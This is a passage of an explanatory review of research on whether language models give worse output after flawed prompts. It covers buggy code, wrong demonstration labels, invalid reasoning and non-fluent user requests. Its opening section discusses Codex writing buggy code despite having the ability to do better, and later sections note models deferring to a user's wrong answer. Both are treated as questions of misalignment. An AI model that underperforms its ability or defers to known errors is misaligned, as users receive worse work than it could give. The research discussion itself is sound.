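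This reply works better for the individual bugs than for the whole prompt. Each buggy function came with a polished docstring, and often with sample results that the code would not produce. Three such functions in a row are surely rarer on GitHub than three ordinary buggy functions. They also give mixed evidence about the author, who seems to document carefully and program badly. Measurements inside the model, like those by Karvonen and by Jiao and colleagues for chess, would be more conclusive, but Chen and colleagues made none on Codex. The small gain from the instruction does show that Codex still had some of the ability it failed to use after a buggy prompt.

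Whether "misaligned" is the right word is a separate dispute. One argument for it is that it distinguishes this problem from incompetence. More training of the same kind should fix incompetence, but it would only make a model better at continuing a buggy file with similar bugs. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed remedies such as removing buggy code from the training data, labeling training code by quality and requesting code with the best label, and training on human judgments of the output. They also predicted that Codex would continue insecure code with insecure code, and would introduce some flaws even after fairly good prompts.

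One objection to calling this behavior misalignment is that Codex did what its training rewarded. Chen and colleagues granted that it is unclear how far such a model has intentions, and they put "chooses" and "deliberately" in quotation marks. Another objection is that the file doesn't always make clear what the user wants. Someone building a test set for a bug-finding tool may want another buggy function, and a base model receives the same text from that person as from someone who wants working software. The term is defensible as a description of the mismatch between the output and what the user wants. It doesn't identify the cause, because a model that inferred a careless author and one that continued an abstract pattern of failure would both meet the definition.

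### A bug inside the unfinished function

Several later experiments resemble the Codex test but put the bug somewhere else. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put it in the function the model had to finish. They took correct HumanEval solutions, changed one operator to its opposite, such as plus to minus, and kept the cases where the changed program failed a test. Then they cut each program off at a line after the change and had the model write the rest. In one of the 1,896 resulting prompts, a function that should detect an overdrawn bank account subtracts deposits instead of adding them.

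They compared this with prompts containing the correct first part of the solution and prompts containing only the docstring and the function's opening line. The table shows pass@1 for two families of open code models.

| Model | Correct first part | No first part | Buggy first part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
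| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

The cause of this result is close to the opposite of the cause of the Codex result, though it looks like an extreme case of the same effect. Dinh and colleagues inspected outputs from the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen and found that in about 90% of failing cases the model hadn't reacted to the bug. Its common completions were the same as those it gave after the correct first part. The tests run the whole function, including the buggy part, which the model can't edit, and the data contain only bugs that make the original ending fail. A model that ignored the changed operator would therefore score close to zero, as these models did.

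CodeGen mostly went on writing the ending a competent programmer would have written, which no longer fitted the buggy code. A model that had inferred a careless author would have changed its continuation. The result therefore supports neither author inference nor the copying of errors. Damaged input is the closest explanation, although only the code that the model had to continue was damaged, and the docstring still described what the function should do.

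The models sometimes wrote correct programs within these rules despite the bug. In one case the bug changed a "not equal" test to an "equal" test, and the model worked around it with a different, correct solution. Completions succeeded more often when the bug was on or near the last line of the prompt. In other cases the code in the prompt may leave no sensible way to reach a correct program, and a good programmer would go back and fix it.

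Dinh and colleagues therefore tried correcting the bug automatically. One method used a language model to find the line most likely to contain the bug, based on the gap between the probability of the token in the code and that of the model's top-ranked token. A second model rewrote that line before CodeGen finished the function. On buggy prompts, this raised the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model's score from 3.1% to 24.9%. Token probabilities can thus help locate a bug that hardly affects an ordinary completion. But the method also rewrote correct lines, which lowered the score on prompts without a bug from 54.9% to 49.6%.

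A single flipped operator is artificial, so Dinh and colleagues repeated the comparison with real mistakes. They paired rejected and accepted programs that the same person had submitted to a programming contest, and gave the models the first half of each. Pass@1 was 24.1–37.8% after the accepted halves and 1.2–4.3% after the rejected ones. With most of the draft removed, it was 2.9–8.6%. Here too the bug stayed in the program under test, so the drop is a poor measure of the quality of what the models added.

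The lack of reaction is compatible with the Codex result. The Codex prompts contained three complete functions, which a model can compare with their docstrings, while the unfinished functions contained one changed symbol. Codex's score could also fall modestly if the model reacted to bugs only occasionally. But the lack of reaction is a reason to doubt that models treat every bug as evidence about the programmer, since a model can infer carelessness from a bug only if it recognizes the bug.

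### Lines where programmers went wrong before

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave models the code that came before a faulty line and had them write the next line. They did this for 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects, and compared each generated line with both the original bug and the later fix. As a control, the models also completed ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files.

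The table shows how often a model's line matched exactly. The last column is the number of exact repeats of the old bug divided by the number of lines that resembled the bug more than the fix.

| Model | Ordinary line reproduced | Fix reproduced | Old bug reproduced | Exact repeats among buggy lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 51.1% |
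| GPT-4 | 29.9% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 26.0% | 10.4% | 7.7% | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 15.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 18.5% | 6.2% | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| CodeGen-350M | 16.7% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 17.9% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4's match rate fell from 29.85% on ordinary lines to 12.27% on error-prone ones. This rate doesn't measure how often the code worked, because nobody ran the lines and a correct line written differently didn't count as a match. Guo and colleagues also state that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bugs. Pooling their counts over the seven models gives 39.8%, so the stated figure is somewhat high, though the repetition is still striking.

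However, the prompts usually did not contain the bug, because most Defects4J fixes change a single line and the code before that line was usually the same before and after the fix. The experiment therefore tests whether models make mistakes in the same places as programmers, which they may do because those lines are hard for everyone. In one example, a program needs one path iterator for shape p1 and another for shape p2, and both the programmer and GPT-3.5 used p1 for the second. This mistake is easy to make when repeating a line and forgetting to change the name.

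GPT-4o's exact repeats point to a cause that the four explanations of prompt-matched quality leave out. The model may have memorized these files in training, and recalling them wouldn't require an estimate of the skill of whoever wrote them. It reproduced the fixes about as often as the bugs, as we would expect if both versions had been in its training data. Guo and colleagues also tested it on ConDefects, a set of bugs from October 2021 to September 2023 that is less likely to be in training data. Exact repeats made up 20.6% of its buggy lines there, compared with 82.6% on Defects4J. The two collections differ in other ways, but the drop is large enough to make memorization the best explanation for much of the Defects4J result.

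Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, searched training data for 16,899 one-statement Java bugs and their fixes. They worked mainly with StarCoder2, a family of code models whose training data is public. The data contained neither version in 67% of cases, both in 13%, only the fix in 14% and only the bug in 7%. The researchers then had the models continue the code that preceded each bug, five times per case, and looked for exact matches.

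Models reproduced bugs most often when the training data contained only the buggy version, which supports memorization as an explanation. When the data contained only the fixed version, models were only slightly more likely to write the fix. But they wrote bugs more often than fixes in every group, including when the data contained neither version, a case that memorization of the specific line can't explain.

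Part of the reason may be how researchers assemble such collections. Every case comes from code where a programmer wrote the bug first. A model that writes what programmers typically write will do badly on a sample chosen for typical mistakes, even if the mistakes are rare overall. A model that does this would be reproducing a common error, without needing to judge whether this particular programmer was careless. Al-Kaswan and colleagues similarly suggest that these bugs are "natural" slips that got past tests and reviewers.

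Length may contribute too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that fixes tend to be longer than bugs, and a longer line has more places to depart from an exact match. A model that gives each token of a ten-token bug a probability of 0.80 will write the whole line 10.7% of the time. If it gives each token of a twelve-token fix a probability of 0.81, it will write that line 8.0% of the time. This may help explain why, in their results, StarCoder2's output matched the bug more often than the fix when neither version was in the training data, even though its average token probability (a geometric mean) was higher for the fix in 57% of those pairs.

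The link with exposure is also less certain than it would be with a controlled experiment. Bugs found in the collection without their fixes had survived for 14,152 commits (saved changes to a project) on average, more than twice the overall mean of 6,169. Long-lived bugs presumably look the most natural to readers, and a model might write them more often whether or not it had seen them. To separate the effect of exposure from that of looking natural, someone would have to add chosen bugs to one model's training data and leave them out of another's.

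Neither experiment varied the quality of the prompt, so neither can show that poor code in the prompt leads to poor code in the output. But they show that a model can reproduce a programmer's exact mistake for reasons unrelated to the programmer's skill. A familiar-looking bug in the output is therefore weaker evidence that the model was imitating a careless author.

### Coding agents in existing projects

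Much code now comes from coding agents, which are assistant models that read a project's files, edit them and run tests over many steps. An agent's prompt therefore includes existing code from the project, whatever its quality. If the prediction about Codex and insecure code also held for agents, an agent would write worse code in a badly kept project than in a tidy one.

The closest evidence comes from SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly add to a program they have written. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, reports that in most runs the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Telling the agents to write good code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. The instruction given to Codex had a similarly weak effect.

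Author inference would predict this, since the agent wrote the earlier code itself. But the same thing would happen to a person who kept adding features to an awkward design, because bad structure makes the next change harder and each round brings more requirements. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to give the agent the same new feature to add to a good and a bad version of the program, and make sure the feature was equally easy to add to both.

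Research on security has the same gap. Kadam reports that Asare and colleagues put GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in situations where programmers had introduced a security flaw, and that it reproduced the flaw more often than the fix. As in the Defects4J design, the prompt stops before the mistake. Kadam also ran current agents on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real projects, and found that the leading ones wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. The tasks don't compare secure with insecure surrounding code, so an agent might write insecure code as often in a project with no flaws.

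In program translation, however, one study found that language models did not reproduce the code smells in their input. Code smells are signs of poor design or style, such as needless duplication. Feischl and Kern, whose work is described in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025), had models translate programs from one programming language into another and compared the smells before and after. The translations instead had smells like those the models had learned in training for the target language.

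If output quality always matched the prompt, originals with code smells should have produced translations with the same kinds of smells. But translation differs from plain continuation because it asks for a new text in another language, and the writer of that text need not have written the original. Many smells are also specific to one language and have no equivalent in the other. The finding is evidence against a general rule that poor code in the prompt leads to poor output, but it doesn't test whether an agent would match the habits of a file it is adding to.

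Conversations between programmers and ChatGPT give some weaker evidence of the same kind. Moratis and colleagues examined 334 exchanges in which a programmer supplied code and asked for it to be improved (Paul and colleagues also describe this study). ChatGPT's code usually violated fewer style rules than the programmer's. The requests explicitly presented the poor code as something to correct. Moratis and colleagues also acknowledged that the exchanges came from a collection of successful conversations.

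No one appears to have published a repeat of the Codex test on current models, or a controlled comparison of agents in well-maintained and poorly maintained versions of the same project. A repeat would need newer and harder problems than HumanEval's, because the strongest models solve nearly all of those and were probably trained on them. It could use problems from contests held after a model's training data ends, as Kadam did for other comparisons. It would also need to record whether a model mentions or corrects the earlier bugs, which Codex could not do because it could only continue the file.

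## Do wrong worked examples lead to wrong answers?

In the Codex test, each prompt contained three finished functions followed by a new problem. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call each worked example a demonstration. The model gets no further training and continues from the demonstrations with an answer of the same form. Most research on wrong demonstrations uses classification instead of code, because an experimenter can make a classification example wrong by changing one word. Suppose the task is to label restaurant reviews, and the prompt ends with "The dessert was perfect" and a blank for the label.

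| Review in the prompt | Correct label | Random label | Consistently wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold. | negative | negative | positive |
| We're coming back next week. | positive | negative | negative |
| The waiter forgot us twice. | negative | positive | positive |
| The bread alone is worth the trip. | positive | positive | negative |

Random and consistently wrong labels are evidence of different authors. Someone who can't tell praise from complaint will get about half the labels right, as in the random column. Guessing would produce 16 wrong labels in a row only once in 65,536 attempts, so consistently wrong labels point to an author who can tell the reviews apart but has swapped the two words by mistake, as a joke or under some private convention. Neither author is much like an ordinary weak writer, who gets the easy cases right and makes mistakes on the hard ones.

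### The dispute over random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's worked examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The tests covered six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt.

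Other changes to the demonstrations reduced performance more. Scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when unrelated sentences replaced the example texts, and by 5 to 16 points when random English words replaced the labels and the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. On their account, the model learned in pretraining which texts go with which labels, so it doesn't need the demonstrations for that.

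The models went on giving right answers after a prompt by someone who was apparently guessing. This is limited evidence against author inference, because the scoring records only which label was most probable and so misses part of any effect. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to an author who guesses between two labels and 1% to an author who is right 95% of the time. It should then give the right label a probability of 50.45%, which counts as a correct answer. A model could therefore be almost certain that the author was ignorant without losing any accuracy. Real models are less exact, and small biases towards one label would turn some of those narrow margins into errors.

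Min and colleagues also tried consistently wrong labels, which are a stricter test because they make the wrong label more probable than the right one. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. In multiple choice, it kept 97% of the improvement that correct demonstrations gave.

The multiple-choice result is harder for author inference to explain. The questions covered elementary science and common sense, and a wrong answer to one doesn't establish a rule for the next, so the only pattern the model could copy was being wrong. Someone who has just missed 16 such questions will probably miss the next one, but GPT-J hardly changed its answers.

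*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) replied to Min and colleagues three months later. It varied the share of correctly labeled demonstrations across 17 classification datasets. In a linear fit to the results, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points between all-correct and all-wrong demonstrations.

The effect varied so much between tasks that an average can mislead. The slope was 0.815 on one hate speech dataset, while on a few others accuracy rose slightly as the labels got worse. The slope was lowest on tasks that the models could barely do even with correct demonstrations. Wrong labels can do little harm on tasks where correct labels don't help, so including many such tasks lowers the average. Min and colleagues also acknowledged variation between datasets, including a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentences from financial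 news.

Most items in the hate-speech dataset belong to one class, so making labels wrong also changes how often each label appears in the prompt, which explains part of the result. When the researchers balanced the classes in five imbalanced datasets, the average slope fell but was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, a larger base model.

The choice of measure matters as well. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* introduces a ratio for the share of the benefit that depends on correct labels:

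(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

For example, if a model scores 60% with no demonstrations, 80% with correct ones and 75% with random ones, the ratio is 5/20. The five-point loss is small relative to the 80% score, but it is a quarter of the 20 points that correct demonstrations added.

The two groups also read answers from the models differently. In the direct method, the experimenter picks the label that is most probable after the review. In the channel method, the experimenter puts each label before the review and picks the one that makes the review most probable. Wrong labels do less harm under the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for many of their headline results. A detailed description of the task reduces the harm, and adding more demonstrations increases it. The findings are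 therefore compatible. Random labels do little harm on average under some methods, while consistently wrong labels can do a lot of harm on tasks the model can otherwise do.

### Where the wrong answer appears in the network

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examined what happens inside 11 models when they follow false demonstrations, which neither study above did. Within each prompt, the false demonstrations consistently gave each class the label of another. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy over 14 datasets was on average 28 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels.

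A loss of accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model is following the false rule, because a confused model would lose accuracy too. Tasks with three or more classes can distinguish confusion from rule-following, because a confused model should spread its errors over all the wrong labels. As the number of demonstrations rose to 40, GPT-J became twice as likely to choose the particular wrong label that the prompt's rule called for, which shows that it was following the rule.

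Each of GPT-J's 28 layers adds to the activations, and an output step then turns them into token probabilities. Halawi and colleagues applied this step after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the network would have answered had it stopped there.

Accuracy rose similarly in the early layers after correct and swapped demonstrations. The results separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, with accuracy then continuing to rise after correct demonstrations and falling after swapped ones. The other models showed the same pattern, each with its own point of separation, and so did three versions trained to follow instructions. Halawi and colleagues call the late decline "overthinking".

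They then switched off the late layers and, in a separate test, only the attention heads in those layers. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Correct labels, full model | Swapped labels, full model | Swapped labels, late layers off | Swapped labels, late attention heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.2% | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
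| GPT-J, 6 billion | 65.5% | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 61.7% | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% |

Switching off GPT-J's late layers recovered 10.3 of the 28.1 points of accuracy it had lost after incorrect demonstrations, and reduced accuracy after correct ones by only 1.5 points. Nearly all of the recovery came from switching off the attention heads in those layers. The gain was smaller in GPT2-XL. In GPT-NeoX it was 0.9 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so there may have been no real gain.

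Halawi and colleagues next looked for individual attention heads that copy false labels, which they called false induction heads. Such a head attends to the labels in earlier demonstrations, especially those of items in the same class as the new one, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to. To find these heads in GPT-J, they used a toy task that labeled vegetables "sport". When the prompt ended with "beet", the heads attended to the word "sport" after tomato, garlic and kale.

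Removing the five heads that scored highest on the toy task, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and swapped demonstrations by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real datasets. Accuracy after correct demonstrations hardly changed. Removing five random heads did little and sometimes widened the gap. When half the demonstrations were wrong, removing the same five top-scoring heads narrowed the gap by just 15%.

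These heads are a known mechanism for surface pattern continuation. A head finds an earlier item of the same kind and promotes its label, which requires no estimate of who wrote the prompt. The network must still represent beets and tomatoes as the same kind of item, so the copying depends on meaning rather than spelling. Removing the heads left more than 60% of the gap. Other copying heads or author inference could account for the rest. Halawi and colleagues add that deleting a head may itself disturb the network.

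The layer-by-layer results also show that GPT-J's intermediate layers contained some right answers that it didn't output. This resembles Maia-2, which represented threats on the board while predicting that a beginner would overlook them. The logit lens is stronger evidence than a probe because it uses the network's own output step instead of a classifier trained for the purpose. But the recovered accuracy of 47.7% is 18 points below GPT-J's accuracy after correct demonstrations, so many right answers were either missing at that stage or in a form that the output step couldn't use.

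GPT-J may have learned that "positive" meant "bad" in this prompt. To test this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". The intermediate layers then did no better than chance after false demonstrations, and the researchers concluded that the truth of the labels matters. The test shows that the earlier layers rely on the ordinary meanings of the words, but the later layers may still have been learning a new meaning, as many people would after 40 consistent examples.

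A model can also apply a false rule to a case whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the demonstrations is one too high. To continue the pattern, the model must add one to a new sum, and the attention heads involved pass along this operation instead of a label. The researchers also found other groups of heads that help process false demonstrations.

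Models can also copy the labels in the examples regardless of what the labels mean. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 12% or less when every demonstration had the same label. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer "dog". The paper argues that a Bayesian learner would ignore nonsense labels because they are uninformative. This claim is doubtful for a model trained to continue text, since an author who has written only nonsense labels so far will probably write another.

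### Wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer

In chain-of-thought prompting, demonstrations include the reasoning between question and answer, which often helps a model solve multi-step problems. Researchers can make this reasoning wrong while keeping the answer right.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote demonstrations of this kind by hand for *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The nonsense solution starts from the fact that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39, the correct answer.

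Wang and colleagues gave these demonstrations to InstructGPT, an early assistant model, with 800 school math problems. The model solved 15.4% of the problems when the demonstrations gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid reasoning, and 39.5% when the reasoning was invalid. The researchers say invalid reasoning keeps 80–90% of the performance, which compares the scores directly. Measured from the 15.4% baseline, invalid reasoning kept 73% of the gain that valid reasoning produced.

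InstructGPT didn't copy the invalid reasoning. When its answer was right, its steps were almost always sound, and when its answer was wrong, it made the same kinds of mistakes as after valid demonstrations. The steps in the demonstrations did have to be relevant, though. After demonstrations that reasoned about other numbers and other subjects, it solved only 11.0% of the problems, fewer than with no reasoning. The model seems to have learned little of the demonstrations' logic, but to have learned from them to work step by step from the numbers in the question.

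Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) report similar results on harder problems in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*. They tested Codex on 23 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark, with three demonstrations each. Average accuracy was highest when the demonstrations contained valid reasoning, slightly lower with invalid reasoning and lowest with answers alone. The original demonstrations for three of these tasks already contained unnoticed errors, including the claim that −61 times −3 is 123.

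Codex did worse after buggy functions, but bad logic in the demonstrations had little effect on it. One possible reason is that a buggy function fails at its task, whereas each of these demonstrations ended in the right answer. If an author's reasoning is gibberish but their answers are always correct, a model could reasonably predict another correct answer. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that models copy bad steps than against author inference.

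Nonsense reasoning may also lower accuracy mostly for reasons other than its being wrong. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in demonstrations and gave the correct answer to each altered question. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. An unusual demonstration can therefore act as damaged input and lower accuracy even when it contains no error.

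More bad demonstrations do more damage. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that faulty reasoning with correct final answers halved accuracy on school math and date problems when the prompt contained 40 examples. Author inference would predict that the effect grows, because each example adds evidence about the author, but copying and the buildup of distracting text would also make it grow.

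### Mistakes inserted into a model's own reasoning

A mistake can also appear partway through the model's own answer, where it is direct evidence about the writer of the next step. Researchers create such mistakes by interrupting a model's reasoning, replacing one step with a wrong one and letting the model continue. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used this method to test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer at all. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the results varied widely. An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake or may never have relied on the written steps.

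*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates these cases by what the model writes next. In one example, the inserted step claims that the Golgi apparatus, which packages proteins, is the cell's main site of energy production. A model can bypass the claim and reason correctly about mitochondria, correct it openly, or accept it and give the wrong answer. In a sample from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small assistant model, the inserted step put A to the right of C when the facts implied the reverse. The model accepted the step and chose the wrong option.

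*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, often reach the right answer after an inserted error, even when the error has corrupted the written reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often models recover from their own mistakes. On a set of competition math problems, reasoning models recovered in 40.8% of cases and ordinary assistant models in 17.8%. But the ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions.

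Models can recover from a mistake in the text, so it needn't determine the quality of everything after it. The mistake may still affect what follows, though, and these models failed to recover from most of their own errors on the math problems. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that changing the style of the text without changing its meaning can also impair recovery, so part of the harm from an inserted error may come from a style that differs from the model's own.

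### Whether the effect persists in current models

Consistently wrong demonstrations still lead assistant models to wrong answers. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.5% on eight classification tasks with no demonstrations, 79.3% after eight correct ones and 52.8% after eight with flipped labels. The model did worse with flipped labels than with no demonstrations, unlike GPT-J in the experiments of Min and colleagues.

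*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that demonstrations of reasoning no longer improve the mathematical reasoning of strong models, which tend to ignore the content and follow only the format. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), ordinary reasoning demonstrations significantly lowered the accuracy of models specialized in reasoning. A test of wrong demonstrations on such models therefore needs correct demonstrations as its control. If the control had no demonstrations, researchers could mistake harm that any demonstration would cause for an effect of the errors.

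Earlier wrong answers to the same question also have a large effect. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply, and then asking for a solution. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped by 38% on math and 40% on coding, and the models often repeated the answer they were shown. These results are weaker evidence about author inference than results from wrong answers to different questions would be, because the model can copy the error directly. When the wrong answer comes from the user, the model may also be deferring to the user, which is a form of accommodation.

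Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test with worked examples in *When Context Misleads*. They wrote 3,500 problems in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contains a pseudoscientific rule, several examples worked out under it and a new question. They hinted in the wording that the rule is a personal theory or an unsupported revision but never called it false. The table shows how often each model gave the true answer or the one the false rule implies.

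| Model | True answer | False rule's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% |

The demonstrations reduced the share of true answers more than the stated rule did. In base models from the Qwen3 family, removing the demonstrations raised this share (among answers that fitted either rule) by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for removing the stated rule.

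Someone who explains a false theory, works through several examples and poses another problem may well want the answer under that theory, so following the false rule isn't always a failure to serve the user. The benchmark counts this answer as wrong because of hints that a careful reader could interpret either way. Its scores show that current models readily extend a false rule to new cases, but they can't show whether a model inferred that the writer was ignorant or gave the answer it inferred the writer wanted.

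Training changes how readily models follow false demonstrations. Li and colleagues found that two existing methods for teaching models to learn from demonstrations made them more likely to follow false ones, lowering the share of true answers by up to 15 percentage points. They then trained four models on examples in which the demonstrated rule only sometimes applied to the question. The share of true answers rose by an average of 9.2 points, and the models also got better at learning from valid demonstrations.

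## Do typos, informal English and weak writing get worse answers?

Most people who use an assistant model type a question in a hurry, perhaps in their second language, rather than giving it buggy functions or false worked examples. Since the user isn't the author of the reply, author inference predicts that flaws in the question affect the reply at most indirectly.

"Weak writing" also covers several things. The table lists seven, with invented questions about an elderly woman's medicine as examples. Each could lead to a worse answer even if the reader infers nothing about the writer.

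| Cue | Example | Problem for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "Is hydralyzine safe for her?" | Could be hydralazine, for blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, for itching |
| Grammar | "She fall down take tablet" | Unclear whether she fell before or after the tablet |
| Informal register | "Her tummy's been playing up" | Could mean pain, nausea or diarrhea |
| Dialect | "She been taking it" | In African American English, stress on "been" means she started long ago, which other readers may miss |
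| Vocabulary | "She lost the sugar thing" | Could be a glucose meter or her insulin |
| Organization | A dose in the first line, a correction in the last | The reader may use the wrong dose |
| Thin content | "Is her dose OK?" | No dose |

These are all cases of damaged input, but wording can also be unfamiliar to a model without obscuring any information. A misspelled word splits into tokens that seldom appear together in the training text, where medical facts mostly appear near clinical terms, not near "tummy". A test of author inference therefore has to change how a prompt is written while keeping its information intact. This is feasible for spelling but impossible for thin content, because the flaw is the missing information.

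### Five dimensions of fluency

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate these cues on a large scale. They took real Chinese-language requests to chatbots for writing tasks such as summarizing, editing or drafting a letter. A language model, Qwen3-32B, translated each request into English several times, at different skill levels from 1 to 4 on five dimensions of a rubric for grading learners' essays: Content (relevance and development of ideas), Organization, Vocabulary, Language Use (grammar) and Mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitalization). One request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate" at the lowest level, and has "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates" at the highest.

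The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts. Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of them to 34 open-weight models with 0.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The assistants' replies did not substantially reproduce the prompts' misspellings and grammatical errors. A base model continuing a misspelled letter, by contrast, should keep misspelling, whether it had inferred that the writer spells poorly or was just copying the pattern.

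Replies did match prompts in other ways. In three models outside the 34 (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), prompts that scored higher for Content, Organization and Vocabulary got replies that scored higher on the same rubric.

Another model then graded how well each reply served the request, from 1 to 5. Among the 34 models, each additional point on a dimension of prompt fluency was associated with a reply quality score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Zhou and colleagues repeated this analysis on pairs of requests with similar meanings, again with the three other models. The table shows the direction of each association with the other dimensions held constant.

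| Dimension of the prompt | Writing level of the reply | Quality of the reply, 34 models | Quality of the reply, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Higher | Higher (larger effect) | Higher |
| Organization | Higher | Left out | About zero |
| Vocabulary | Higher | Higher (smaller effect) | Higher |
| Language Use | Lower | Higher (smaller effect) | Lower |
| Mechanics | Lower | Higher (larger effect) | Higher |

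For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.21 points, so one more point of fluency had about the same effect as using a model 1.6 to 4.6 times as large. If the effects simply add up, moving a prompt from the bottom to the top of all four dimensions would gain roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, which users would notice.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes contribute less to this gap than higher-level qualities of the writing. Their figures fit that conclusion poorly, because Mechanics has one of the two larger effects on quality. The models didn't copy misspellings, but prompts with misspellings still got worse answers. We would expect damaged input to have this effect. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest that Content and Mechanics may matter most because they determine how clearly a request comes across.

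The negative signs in the table probably mean less than they seem to. A clumsy translation tends to be weak on several dimensions at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. The estimate for one dimension may be too high, offset by a negative estimate for a related one. Zhou and colleagues left Organization out of the 34-model analysis because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions, but they kept it in the other two analyses.

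### What FABLE can't separate

The grading method makes it hard to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of style. The grader saw a complete reference translation of the original request, not the prompt that the model received. Suppose the request asked for an email of 120 words, but the clumsy translation dropped the limit and the model wrote 300 words. The model would get a low grade even though it followed its prompt. This is the right way to measure what the user loses, but it counts any detail lost in translation as a drop in quality. The problem is most likely to affect the content dimension, because the instructions for its lowest level asked the translating model for ideas that were vague, off-topic or insufficient.

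Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some information was lost. Their ratings hardly varied with the level of fluency requested, which suggests that lost information was not the main cause. But with only 100 translations, a correlation below about 0.2 would be indistinguishable from zero.

The graders were also imperfect. On 100 replies, the quality grades had a correlation of 0.55 with the average grade from two people. The model's fluency scores had a correlation of 0.47 with known proficiency on 656 texts by learners. Random error in the quality grades only makes the estimates less precise, and random error in the fluency scores usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. A consistent bias would be worse, for instance if a grader given a polished reference translation scored replies in equally polished English higher,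 whatever their substance.

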